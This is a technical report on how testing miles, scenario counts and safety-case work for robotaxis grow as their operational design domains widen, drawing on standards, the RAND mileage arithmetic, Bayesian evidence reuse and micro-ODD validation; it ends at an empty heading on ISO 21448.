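# How the effort of assuring autonomous vehicles grows as their operating conditions widen

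## Operational design domains and the work of assuring them

An autonomous vehicle can drive on public roads without a person steering or supervising it. The most familiar ones are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers around a city. The American company Waymo had opened its robotaxis to the public in ten US cities by early 2026 and planned to start in London later that year (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). Baidu's Apollo Go runs a similar service in Wuhan and other Chinese cities.

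Developers design each autonomous vehicle to operate only within a specified set of roads, places, speeds, weather, light and traffic conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). Before the vehicle carries passengers, the developer (and usually a regulator) wants good grounds for thinking it safe enough within its ODD. Assurance is the work of providing those grounds and keeping them up to date, and it takes labour, testing, calendar time and money. A robotaxi company that wants to grow must either widen the ODD or drive more within it, so the amount of extra assurance needed for each step matters a good deal.

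### The vocabulary of driving automation

Most of the terms come from SAE J3016, a taxonomy by the engineering association SAE International. In 2021, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE issued a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. It defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can do the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The task consists of steering, braking and accelerating, monitoring the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not include deciding where or when to go.

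J3016 has six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, and an ADS belongs to one of the top three. If something fails or the vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD, a person must be ready to take over at Level 3, whereas a Level 4 ADS must reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, by itself. In one of the taxonomy's examples, a vehicle confined to a city centre suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, pulls on to the shoulder, parks and summons help. A Level 5 ADS must do the same, but its ODD has no limits. Robotaxis are Level 4, so they cannot rely on anyone in the car to step in if the ODD is badly defined.

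Rider-only operation is driving on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo made the first such trip in 2015, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), but a trained operator sat in the driver's seat for most of the 20 million road miles the company had logged by 2020. A release is a version of the driving software that the developer has approved for the fleet. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that Waymo approves a whole configuration, meaning particular hardware and software in a particular vehicle for a particular use, such as ride-hailing.

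### What an ODD contains

ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle testing, reproduces the J3016 definition in its *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which a system or feature "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent.

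That definition does not specify which conditions to list. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts them into three groups. Scenery covers whatever does not move, such as zones, road types, lanes, surfaces, junctions, bridges and temporary roadworks. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the moving objects, which are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

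The table gives a short ODD for an imaginary robotaxi, next to the real one in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission.

| Attribute | ISO 34503 group | Imaginary robotaxi | Waymo in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Scenery | City streets and car parks; traffic keeps right; no freeways or tram tracks | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, car parks, driveways |
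| Speed limits | Scenery | Up to 35 mph | All |
| Area | Scenery | One district of 50 square miles | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California |
| Weather | Environment | Dry or light rain; no fog, snow or ice | All rain and fog; no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Light | Environment | Day, and night on lit streets | All hours |
| Other road users | Moving objects | Cars, lorries, buses, cyclists, pedestrians | No separate entry |

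The ODDs in the two columns differ in form as well as in breadth. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a restrictive ODD, which admits only what it lists, from a permissive one, which admits everything it does not exclude. Waymo's ODD is close to the permissive kind. It is quick to write down, but the company must handle every kind of rain and every odd junction in its territory, including those nobody anticipated.

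The approved ODD is also the maximum range of conditions in which the cars may operate. In the same filing, Waymo reserves the right to hold some or all of its cars to narrower limits at certain hours, near certain road features or in certain weather. An outsider who reads only the permit will tend to overestimate the range of conditions in which the fleet operates on a given day.

The boundaries of the ODD limit the scope of the safety case and of testing, as *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) notes. In ISO's process, testers first analyse the ODD to create a set of scenarios, then choose behaviours to try in them, and finally compare the scenarios with the ODD to find what they have missed. They also have to test at and beyond the boundary, since a Level 4 vehicle must recognise that it is leaving its ODD and stop safely.

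### Three kinds of expansion

A robotaxi service can move into more territory under the same conditions, take on new conditions, or drive more miles where it already has approval. People tend to call all three "scaling", but they require different assurance work.

Waymo's 2025 expansion in California widened its operating conditions almost entirely by adding territory. On 21 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles let the company deploy in more parts of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento. The permitted roads, speeds, weather and hours stayed exactly as the department had approved them on 17 March, though the amendment also added a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo describes its technology as "highly transferable" but still commits to thorough validation before it drives without a human in any new area. Its staff study how people drive there, identify the local traffic law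 and update the software to suit. The added work therefore consists mainly of local checks, and the older evidence about rain or night driving keeps much of its value.

It keeps that value only if the new place has no conditions that the old ODD left out. ISO uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the actual conditions where the vehicle will operate, which may go beyond the ODD. Moving the imaginary robotaxi to a city with trams, which planners would see as more territory, would add a new condition for testers.

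National borders add another difficulty because the standard of good driving may differ between countries. European type-approval rules compare an ADS with a competent and careful human driver. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a way to quantify that standard, in which expert assessors record their opinion of how well a person drives. Covering Europe's different countries and driving cultures would need "a significant scaling up" of the method, according to the paper.

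New conditions change what the vehicle must be able to do. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer, gives the example of one car following another on a highway. The safe gap depends on both cars' speeds, the response time and how hard the cars can brake, and snow severely reduces braking. A car at speed *v* with deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop once braking begins. At 100 km/h, that is about 48 metres if the car decelerates at 8 m/s², and about 193 metres if snow cuts the deceleration to 2 m/s² (both decelerations are illustrative). So even if a following distance passes every test in clear weather, those tests provide very little evidence that it is safe in snow.

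A developer who adds rain to an ODD has to assure the change from dry to wet as well as driving in rain. When rain begins, a gap that was safe on a dry road may suddenly be too short, and the car needs time to lengthen it. Fraunhofer's researchers ask whether the car could still brake hard enough if the vehicle ahead made an emergency stop in the meantime, and how long it would take to be safe again. If the braking would fall too far short or the recovery would take too long, the car should abandon the trip and stop.

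The wording of an ODD is a poor guide to the work of assuring it. For example, the machine-readable format of Skoglund and colleagues records direction of travel as a single field with two permitted values, so switching from driving on the right to driving on the left changes only one word. On the road, however, the switch reverses the side from which oncoming traffic arrives, which turns cross that traffic, and the direction vehicles take around roundabouts.

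Adding a new operating condition may even mean reconsidering how much risk is acceptable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that EU Regulation 2022/1426 makes risk acceptance criteria specific to a system's ODD, while the older UN Regulation 157 does not link them to the ODD.

Driving more miles under approved conditions probably adds little to the testing needed before launch, but it increases exposure even if the risk per mile stays the same. Suppose a severe crash happens once in 100 million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a month would have one about every eight years on average, while a fleet that drives 20 million would have one every five months. Favarò and colleagues accordingly include deployment size in the context in which Waymo judges a release. The intended scale affects both the assessment of predicted collisions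 and the target rates for cars that stop improperly or get stranded. Most of the added work is in monitoring, remote assistance and incident response. The extra miles also provide evidence that can confirm or contradict the estimate the developer made before launch.

Real launches usually mix these kinds. London would give Waymo new streets, traffic on the left and more miles, all at once.

### The parts of assurance and how to observe them

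Three standards shape much of the work. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise when a system works as built but its specification or performance is not good enough for the situation. UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (ULSE, 2022), guides the building and evaluation of safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. A safety case is a structured argument supported by evidence.

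Favarò and colleagues, who work at Waymo, divide the task into twelve criteria for approving a release. Some rest on paper analysis, in which staff identify hazards, write requirements and attach a measurable check to each. For collision avoidance, Waymo compares the ADS in conflict scenarios with a reference model of human behaviour. One model it uses internally represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Another criterion compares predicted collisions per million miles with a human benchmark, with an adjustment to make the comparison fair. For the gravest risks, reviewers look at how often they still discover new scenarios with a high potential for injury. Waymo staff themselves report that the context, including the ODD and locations, influences which safety analyses they choose and how many requirements they must verify, so scope affects effort, but they do not say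 by how much.

Neither the paper nor Waymo's California filing gives costs or staff hours for any ODD. Effort has to be inferred from what is publicly visible, and each measure is a rough proxy.

| Component of effort | Unit of observation | Why the reading is rough |
|---|---|---|
| Road testing | Test miles, with or without a driver | A mile in familiar conditions counts the same as a mile in new ones |
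| Scenario testing | Scenarios; simulated miles | Developers can divide and count scenarios as they please |
| Hazard analysis and safety case | Staff time; number of revisions | Outsiders seldom see either |
| Checks in a new place | Months to rider-only launch | Permits, depots and business plans also take months |
| Monitoring in service | Miles watched; incidents; recalls | Incidents rise with miles; a recall can mean that earlier work missed something |

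Mileage figures need particular care because simulated miles can far outnumber road miles. In January 2024, Waymo claimed tens of millions of autonomous miles on public roads and tens of billions in simulation (*Advice Letter 0002*, 2024). At that ratio, very roughly a thousand to one, a combined total would in effect measure computer time.

Calendar dates are also misleading because they don't isolate the time spent on validation. In 2025 the utilities commission approved Waymo's earlier California expansion 45 days after the motor vehicle department did, but that gap was largely a regulator's processing time. For the November amendment, Waymo took 68 days to send the commission its updated passenger safety plan, which partly reflects the company's own timetable.

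Nobody has agreed on when the work of assurance is finished. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of ADS testing at several companies, identifies judging whether evidence suffices as a more fundamental challenge than producing more of it. In *safe to deploy* (2025), Waymo concedes that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for readiness. Two developers with identical ODDs could therefore spend very different sums, and the larger sum might reflect caution or waste as easily as difficulty.

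### What might drive the cost

Deployment scope, meaning the ODD together with the places served and the miles driven there, may be the main driver of assurance effort. At least three other factors could be the main driver instead, and *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a 2024 survey by Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, contains material on two of them.

Model size is the most obvious alternative explanation for the growth in assurance effort. Developers increasingly build driving software from large neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of explicit rules. Ullrich and colleagues do not expect formal proofs of safety for systems this complex at this stage. If they are right, a larger model might need more testing of its behaviour because engineers can establish less by examining its internal workings.

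Frequent releases may add to the work of assurance because networks are retrained between them. Fine-tuning a network changes its weights, and Ullrich and colleagues conclude that this makes earlier validation of the network obsolete. Taken literally, this means a company with a release every month would have to repeat its assurance work twelve times a year even if its ODD never changed. In practice, only part of the work has to be repeated. Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo draws on collisions and near collisions from past operations and compares each release with its predecessors.

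The number of behaviours a vehicle must perform is the remaining alternative explanation for the growth in assurance effort. Testers combine behaviours with conditions to make scenarios, so an additional manoeuvre may need testing in rain, at night and at several kinds of junction.

The survey by Ullrich and colleagues suggests that scope itself affects the burden of assurance. When monitoring reveals that an assumption behind a system no longer holds, they see two remedies, changing the method or narrowing the scope, and the second would make little sense if scope had no bearing on that burden. In practice, though, a wider scope often overlaps with other possible causes of the added work. Future Transport News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo applies the same readiness method before new areas, new vehicle platforms and major software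 upgrades. A freeway launch may need merging manoeuvres, a retrained model and a new release as well as a wider ODD, so the expense could be attributed to any of these changes.

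## How test miles and scenario counts grow with the conditions covered

A developer can gather evidence of safety by driving many miles and counting what goes wrong, or by setting up particular situations and checking how the vehicle handles them. Widening the ODD can increase both kinds of work. The mileage needed depends on how rare the feared event is and how many separate claims the developer wants to support, while the number of scenarios depends mostly on how many conditions testers have to try in combination.

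### The mileage behind a single claim

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Their report, *Driving to Safety*, written for the American research institute RAND Corporation, is the origin of the argument that test driving alone cannot show whether they are before launch. Their benchmark was the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

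Suppose that a vehicle has the same small probability λ of causing a death in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no influence on the next. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − λ)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−λ*n*) when λ is small. A vehicle whose true rate is λ may therefore get through a test by luck, so the tester needs a distance that makes such luck unlikely. For confidence *C* that the rate is no higher than λ, the tester sets the probability of a lucky pass to 1 − *C* and solves for the distance:

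e^(−λ*n*) = 1 − *C*

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / λ

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below a given level, a vehicle must drive, without a death, about three times the average distance between deaths at that level. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The required mileage is a problem mainly for deaths, because the same formula gives much smaller figures for more common events. Kalra and Paddock calculate that demonstrating the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million failure-free miles, which their hundred cars could drive in two months. For reported crashes, the figures are 1.6 million miles and one month.

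The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. If one person died, the same claim would take about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take 11 billion miles to show that autonomous vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, and 215 billion to show a 5% improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all based their estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash counts. That objection does not affect the 275 million, which comes from the formula above. It also matters little for the 11 billion, because a test of that length would include about 99 deaths at the assumed rate.

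Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that ISO 21448 contains the same formula in an annex. The standard does not prescribe a confidence level, though the choice greatly affects the mileage required. Demonstrating the RAND claim would take 92 million miles at 63% confidence and 422 million at 99%, for the same vehicle on the same roads.

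### What breadth does to the mileage

The formula has no term for the breadth of the ODD. For the same acceptable fatality rate, it gives 275 million miles whether a vehicle is confined to one sunny suburb or drives everywhere. Kalra and Paddock had vehicles that drive everywhere in mind, and they note that vehicles with restricted conditions need a different human benchmark. A narrow ODD can even lengthen the test. If people on the permitted roads die at half the national rate, showing that the vehicle matches human drivers there takes 550 million miles.

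Covering more conditions increases the test miles needed when the developer has to make a separate claim for each condition. The table uses the RAND rate and 95% confidence throughout.

| Claim | Failure-free miles |
|---|---|
| One pooled claim for all driving | 275 million |
| Ten claims, for ten conditions that never overlap | 2.75 billion |
| One condition, with test drivers seeking it out | 275 million, all in that condition |
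| One condition found on 2% of miles, in ordinary driving | 13.75 billion |

If the vehicle must pass all ten tests, each claim can keep the same confidence level. A vehicle that exceeds the limit in any one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that condition, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The total test miles therefore grow in proportion to the number of conditions. For a rare condition that the developer cannot seek out, they grow in inverse proportion to how often it occurs. Seeking out snow cuts the last figure in the table by a factor of fifty, but the cars must then travel to snowy places and wait for the season, and this delay offsets some of the benefit of driving fewer miles.

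A developer might prefer the pooled claim because it costs less to test, but it can hide a serious weakness in one condition. If a vehicle's death rate is exactly at the limit on 98% of its miles and ten times the limit on the 2% with snow on the road, its overall rate is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18 times the limit, only 18% over. A test of 275 million miles in this mix of conditions would include 5.5 million miles on snow, and the vehicle would have a 55% chance of driving those without a death.

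The weakness can also disappear from the total. Suppose the vehicle is ten times safer than the limit in ordinary conditions and ten times more dangerous than the limit in snow. With 2% of its miles in snow, its overall rate is about 0.3 times the limit, so the pooled claim is true. If the company then moves the vehicle to a city where 20% of its miles are in snow, the rate rises to 2.08 times the limit, even though the software is the same and the ODD includes no new conditions. For this reason, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes an operating domain by which scenarios can occur in it and how often each one does.

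Requiring the same strict rate in every condition may be too demanding. Kalra and Paddock point out that bad weather is hard for people as well, so a fair human benchmark rate for snow would presumably be higher than the average. If it were ten times higher, the claim for snow would need 27.5 million miles in snow, which would take 1.375 billion miles of ordinary driving to accumulate. An assessor must also decide how finely to divide the ODD. Snow could be treated as one condition or five, and each division raises the required mileage. How fast mileage grows as the ODD widens therefore depends partly on which averages the assessor judges acceptable.

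### Counting constructed scenarios

Testers who build their own scenarios from the ODD don't have to wait for conditions such as snow to occur. Skoglund and colleagues argue that a formally defined ODD narrows the range of scenarios enough to reduce physical testing substantially. They do not measure the reduction, but if they are right, it shrinks each time the ODD widens.

If an ODD has ten attributes, such as weather, light, road type and speed limit, and each has four permitted values, testing every combination would take 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 scenarios. Varying the behaviour of other road users would add more. *Automatic Generation of Road Geometries to Create Challenging Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes testing every combination as infeasible at higher levels of automation, even in simulation.

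Testers usually limit the number of scenarios with combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of any two or three attributes rather than of all attributes at once. A single scenario can cover many of these combinations. For example, if the first scenario is a car driving straight along a straight road in sunshine, *ComOpT* (2021), a tool for testing driving software, next proposes a U-turn at a T-junction in rain. That scenario covers three new pairs: rain with a U-turn, rain with a T-junction, and a U-turn with a T-junction. The tool can also leave out combinations that testers want to avoid.

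The ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations in all. Each scenario covers 45 of them. The smallest set of tests that covers all 720 is a covering array, which must contain at least 16 tests when each attribute has four values.

If the developer widens the ODD by adding a fifth value to one attribute, such as snow to the weather, the number of full combinations rises by 262,144, or 25%. The number of pairs rises by only 36, or 5%, because snow must be paired with each of the four values of the other nine attributes. Four tests in snow can cover these new pairs if each test uses a different value of every other attribute.

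Adding an attribute takes more work. An eleventh attribute with four values quadruples the number of full combinations to 4,194,304 and adds 160 pairs. If all the earlier tests took place at one value of the new attribute, such as right-hand traffic, they already cover 40 of those pairs. Twelve more tests can cover the rest, four for each of the other three values.

The table extends the count to larger groups of conditions.

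| Conditions tested together | Combinations in the original ODD | Added by a fifth value | Added by an eleventh attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 36 (5%) | 160 (22%) |
| 3 | 7,680 | 576 (7.5%) | 2,880 (37.5%) |
| 4 | 53,760 | 5,376 (10%) | 30,720 (57%) |
| All | 1,048,576 | 262,144 (25%) | 3,145,728 (300%) |

If *t* is the number of conditions tested together, adding a fifth value to one attribute in this ODD increases the number of combinations by a fraction *t*/40. The increase is 5% for a tester who needs only pairs and 25%, five times as large, for one who needs all ten attributes together.

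Test mileage follows a similar pattern. Every mile has a value for each of the ten attributes, so if all values were equally common and independent, a given pair of values would occur on one mile in 16. Supporting the RAND claim separately for every pair would then take about 4.4 billion miles. Doing so for every group of three would take 17.6 billion, and for every full combination 288 trillion. Real conditions are far less evenly spread, which pushes these figures up. The extra testing a wider ODD requires can therefore be small or vast, depending on how many conditions must coincide to make the vehicle fail.

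### How many conditions a failure needs

The best statistics on how many conditions combine to cause a failure come from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites empirical studies in which testers could find more than 90% of failures by covering combinations of two to four inputs. If driving software behaved the same way, testers could concentrate on the first rows of the table, where widening the ODD adds relatively few tests. The paper also warns that a covering array can miss a fault that depends on more conditions than the array was built to combine.

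Not all software fits this pattern. *Towards an Automated Unified Framework to Run Applications for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2019) describes an application, unrelated to driving, in which pairwise tests did not trigger most of the failures, and finding all of them took larger combinations. These failures were invalid configurations, whereas most earlier work had looked for errors in code, so the number of factors that must be combined to trigger a failure seems to vary with the kind of fault. That number may also be different for a neural network that misjudges a scene in low sun.

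The evidence for driving itself is indirect. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated tests is adequate, counts pairs of categories as well as single ones on the grounds that driving failures often arise from an interaction between context and behaviour, but this is a reason for the design and not a measurement. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, gives an example in which how critical a scenario is depends on the car's initial speed, the visibility and the distance to a pedestrian.

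A short calculation shows how pairwise testing could miss such a case. It ignores reaction time and uses the same illustrative braking as before, 8 m/s² on a dry road and 2 m/s² on snow. At 50 km/h, the car stops in about 12 metres on a dry road and 48 metres on snow. At 25 km/h on snow, it stops in about 12 metres. Suppose the car can see a pedestrian 100 metres away in clear air and 30 metres away in fog. It can then stop in time at 50 km/h in fog on a dry road, at 50 km/h on snow in clear air, and at 25 km/h on snow in fog. It hits the pedestrian only when the higher speed, snow and fog occur together, so a set of tests could include every pair of these conditions without revealing the failure.

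Engineers know in advance that speed, grip and visibility interact, so they can test every combination of those three and treat less closely related attributes in pairs. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports work that applied three-way combinations to lane changes, and it credits ComOpT with finding numerous failures in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Combinatorial tests can therefore find real faults in a driving system, but these results do not show what share of faults would need a fourth or fifth condition to appear. Until that share is known, the 90% figure from software is only a plausible guess for robotaxis.

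Testing every relevant combination of conditions would still not establish how risky the vehicle is, because a covering array guarantees only that each combination occurs at least once. Passing one test at a snowy roundabout is weak evidence about the next thousand snowy roundabouts. The array and the ODD also omit conditions that nobody has thought to list, and ISO 21448 treats the search for those conditions as a separate activity.

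### Simulation and scenario tests in place of road miles

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten road testing, in work funded by the supplier Continental. They subjectively rated each one on whether its effect is measurable, what could make it invalid, what is still missing before it can be used, and how much testers must know about the system's internals. They conclude that no approach is both broadly accepted and fully worked out, and that none can fully replace road testing. They use automatic emergency braking as their example throughout. This driver-assistance feature is much simpler than a robotaxi, so the difficulties are unlikely to be smaller for an ADS.

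Simulation is the most obvious way to reduce road driving. Companies already replay recorded sensor data through new software, and if they have validated the replay, they may not need a new round of road driving for each software change. Replay is less reliable after a hardware change, because even the mounting position of a sensor can affect what the system detects. A change of ODD can also make it less useful, since recordings from a dry city contain no snow. Developers can simulate snow, but Betschinske and colleagues consider current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles too inaccurate to replace road driving completely.

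To turn scenario results into a risk estimate, testers also need to know how often each scenario occurs. In one method in the review, de Gelder and colleagues list the scenarios in the ODD, estimate how many times per hour the vehicle will meet each scenario *i* (*f*ᵢ), and simulate the vehicle's response to estimate the probability that it fails (*p*ᵢ). The expected number of failures per hour is the sum of *f*ᵢ*p*ᵢ. Expanding to a new city with familiar conditions may change only the frequencies, which a company can estimate from traffic data, whereas new conditions add scenarios whose failure probabilities nobody has measured.

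The sum is only as reliable as the list of scenarios and the values chosen within each. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a common procedure in which testers use combinatorial testing to select ranges, draw values at random from them, and group the results so that one hazardous case represents many. This works if the vehicle behaves similarly between neighbouring values, but Betschinske and colleagues report that this does not hold in general. They also found no agreed threshold for how much of an ODD a set of scenarios must cover.

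### Seeking out rare conditions and correcting for it

Road testers can reduce the miles they need by driving more of them where failures are likely. Importance sampling is the mathematical version of this idea. The tester over-represents a rare condition, then weights each failure by its condition's normal frequency divided by its frequency in the test. Suppose snow covers 2% of ordinary miles and the tester arranges for it to cover half of the test miles. A failure in snow then counts as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 of a failure, and a failure elsewhere counts as 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The tester sees 25 times as much snow per mile and can still estimate the overall failure rate in ordinary driving.

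For the correction to work, the company must know the true frequencies and have chosen the conditions that cause failures. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that applied importance sampling to road tests of this kind. A route has many properties, including its geometry, traffic and weather, and a road where the system has failed before may share only an irrelevant feature with the real cause. The company would also have to estimate the frequencies again for a new city.

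Near misses also provide information about rare events. Extreme value analysis fits a statistical distribution to measurements such as the smallest gap between two cars, then uses it to estimate how often the gap would reach zero. In studies of ordinary driving, the method predicted collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, using much less driving than the failure-free test needs. The estimates depended heavily on which measurement the researchers chose. The method also assumes that near misses and collisions belong to the same distribution, which seems doubtful if some collisions happen because the vehicle never detected the obstacle.

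### Splitting a claim into smaller ones

Decomposition replaces a claim about a very rare event with claims about more common ones. ISO 21448 suggests dividing the path from a fault to an injury into steps: the vehicle behaves hazardously, someone is exposed to the behaviour, nobody can control the situation, and the result is severe. Multiplying the probabilities of the last three steps shows how often hazardous behaviour leads to harm. If the acceptable rate is one injury per 100 million miles, and one in 50 unnecessary emergency stops injures somebody, then the acceptable rate of such stops is one per 2 million miles. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence, the developer needs about 6 million miles without an unnecessary emergency stop, instead of 300 million miles without an injury.

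The saving depends entirely on the figure of one in 50. The review notes that such probabilities can depend on the system, and they can presumably change with the ODD too. Drivers behind a braking robotaxi are less likely to avoid it on a wet road, and a freeway collision is more likely to be severe. A developer who widens the ODD must therefore check these probabilities as well as the rate of unnecessary stops.

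Another form of decomposition separates how often a hazard arises from how likely the vehicle is to mishandle it. For example, the rate of missed detections is the frequency of objects multiplied by the probability of missing one. Testers might estimate the frequency from traffic records and the probability on a closed track. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the combined claim has at least 95% confidence. This could help with the condition that appears on 2% of miles, since the company would not have to encounter it hundreds of thousands of times in ordinary traffic. However, the vehicle must behave the same way on the track as on the street, and test tracks are much simpler than streets.

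Redundancy allows a larger reduction in testing. If two independent detection channels each miss an object once in 10,000 encounters, both miss it once in 100 million, and the developer can test each channel against the 1-in-10,000 rate. This calculation is wrong if the channels share a weakness. Heavy rain may impair cameras and laser sensors at the same time, so a pair that is nearly independent in a dry climate may be much less independent in a wet one.

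### Credit for earlier evidence

A company that enters a new city after millions of safe miles elsewhere will reasonably want those miles to count as evidence of safety there. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to work out how much they should count. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate before testing starts. In the conservative version, the assessor specifies only a few defensible beliefs about the failure rate, then uses the least favourable distribution that fits them.

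Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to the RAND problem. Let *p* be the human death rate, and let ε be an engineering goal a hundred times lower. The assessor has a prior confidence θ that the vehicle meets the goal, based on design checks and simulation. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the vehicle's rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise just above *p*. Safe miles make the second possibility less credible, and for 95% confidence the required distance is

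*n* = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − ε)

where 19 is the odds equivalent of 95%. With θ = 0.9 the answer is 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. With θ = 0.1 it is 476 million. Prior evidence thus reduces road testing only if it is already very strong, and being 90% sure that a new vehicle is a hundred times safer than people would itself take a great deal of assurance work. The benefit also vanishes once people die. When Zhao and colleagues assume 43 deaths and a target 20% below the human rate, the strong prior leads to 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion in the RAND analysis.

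Their analysis of a new city is more directly relevant to a widening ODD. A vehicle has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, and the company wants to make the same claim for City B. Whether it can depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no more dangerous than A.

| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
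| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure exceeds the 69 million miles needed in City A, even though testing there started from nothing. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had a direct belief that the vehicle met its engineering goal in City A. For City B the assessor has only the comparison with A, and removing a 20% doubt about that comparison takes many miles. If nine new cities each started from the same 69 million miles, the expansion would require 171 million miles at 99% confidence and 1.53 billion at 80%. Studying how similar two cities are could therefore be worth more than a large amount of driving in the second one.

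The method does not help when the new conditions are probably harder. With θ = 0.9, if the assessor's confidence that City B is no worse is 10% or less, the guaranteed confidence in the claim for B is zero, however many miles the company drives. The company would then have to drop the comparison and build a separate case for B.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a favourable case in which a vehicle moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence that the vehicle fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000 is 84.4% without any winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The researchers found that the 1,000 winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones. More winter driving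 would add very little, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit the benefit. This numerical example uses no data from a real fleet, and it goes from harder conditions to easier ones, whereas robotaxi companies that add snow or freeways usually face harder ones.

Companies can also spread the testing over time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys in stages. The company bases each stage on a conservative prediction of safe operation over a limited future period, and safe driving during that stage supports a stronger prediction for the next. A given claim still requires the same number of miles, but the company can collect many of them in service, while the early fleet is small enough to limit the harm if the prediction is wrong.

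### Validation in small sub-domains

Developers can also divide a large ODD into micro-ODDs, each a very small set of conditions. They test one thoroughly, then add neighbouring sets until together they cover the intended domain. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tried this with a simulated locomotive that ran the open-source driving software KaITrain in the Munich North shunting yard.

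The operating conditions were severely restricted. The locomotive had one task, to move from one named track to another and stop there, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. The route had four micro-ODDs, with a new one starting wherever the track layout became more complicated. Obstacles were plain cubes because the software only had to detect whether something blocked the track, not identify it. Eight scenario variants, each with seven cube sizes from zero (no cube) to 3 metres, gave 56 test runs.

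The small campaign found several faults. The software detected cubes smaller than 2 metres reliably but missed larger ones, because the default settings for grouping laser points did not suit them. It also stopped for obstacles on a neighbouring track. Its map described 1.5 kilometres of track with only 27 points, so on curves the software misplaced the space the locomotive would pass through. When the track was clear, the locomotive drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

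Each of these faults needed only a few conditions to appear. A large cube went undetected because of its size alone. The false stop needed an obstacle on the next track, a curve and the coarse map. The missing stop needed no obstacle. Schäfer and Cichon could therefore find serious problems by testing very few combinations, although an early research system probably has more simple faults than a mature robotaxi.

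The 56 runs can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Even if all of them had succeeded and had been a random sample of real operation, they would show with 95% confidence only that the locomotive fails in fewer than about 5% of runs. The method is useful because it finds faults early and keeps each addition small. Adding a ninth variant would require seven more runs. Adding two kinds of bad weather and repeating all 56 runs in each would require 112 more, which is the kind of multiplication that micro-ODDs are meant to control.

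Schäfer and Cichon suggest that road vehicles could use the same approach. Its main assumption, that safety in each small domain adds up to safety in the whole, would be harder to justify on roads. A robotaxi can pass from dry road to wet in the middle of a trip, and tests that stay inside each micro-ODD would not cover that transition.

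## Triggering conditions under ISO 21448

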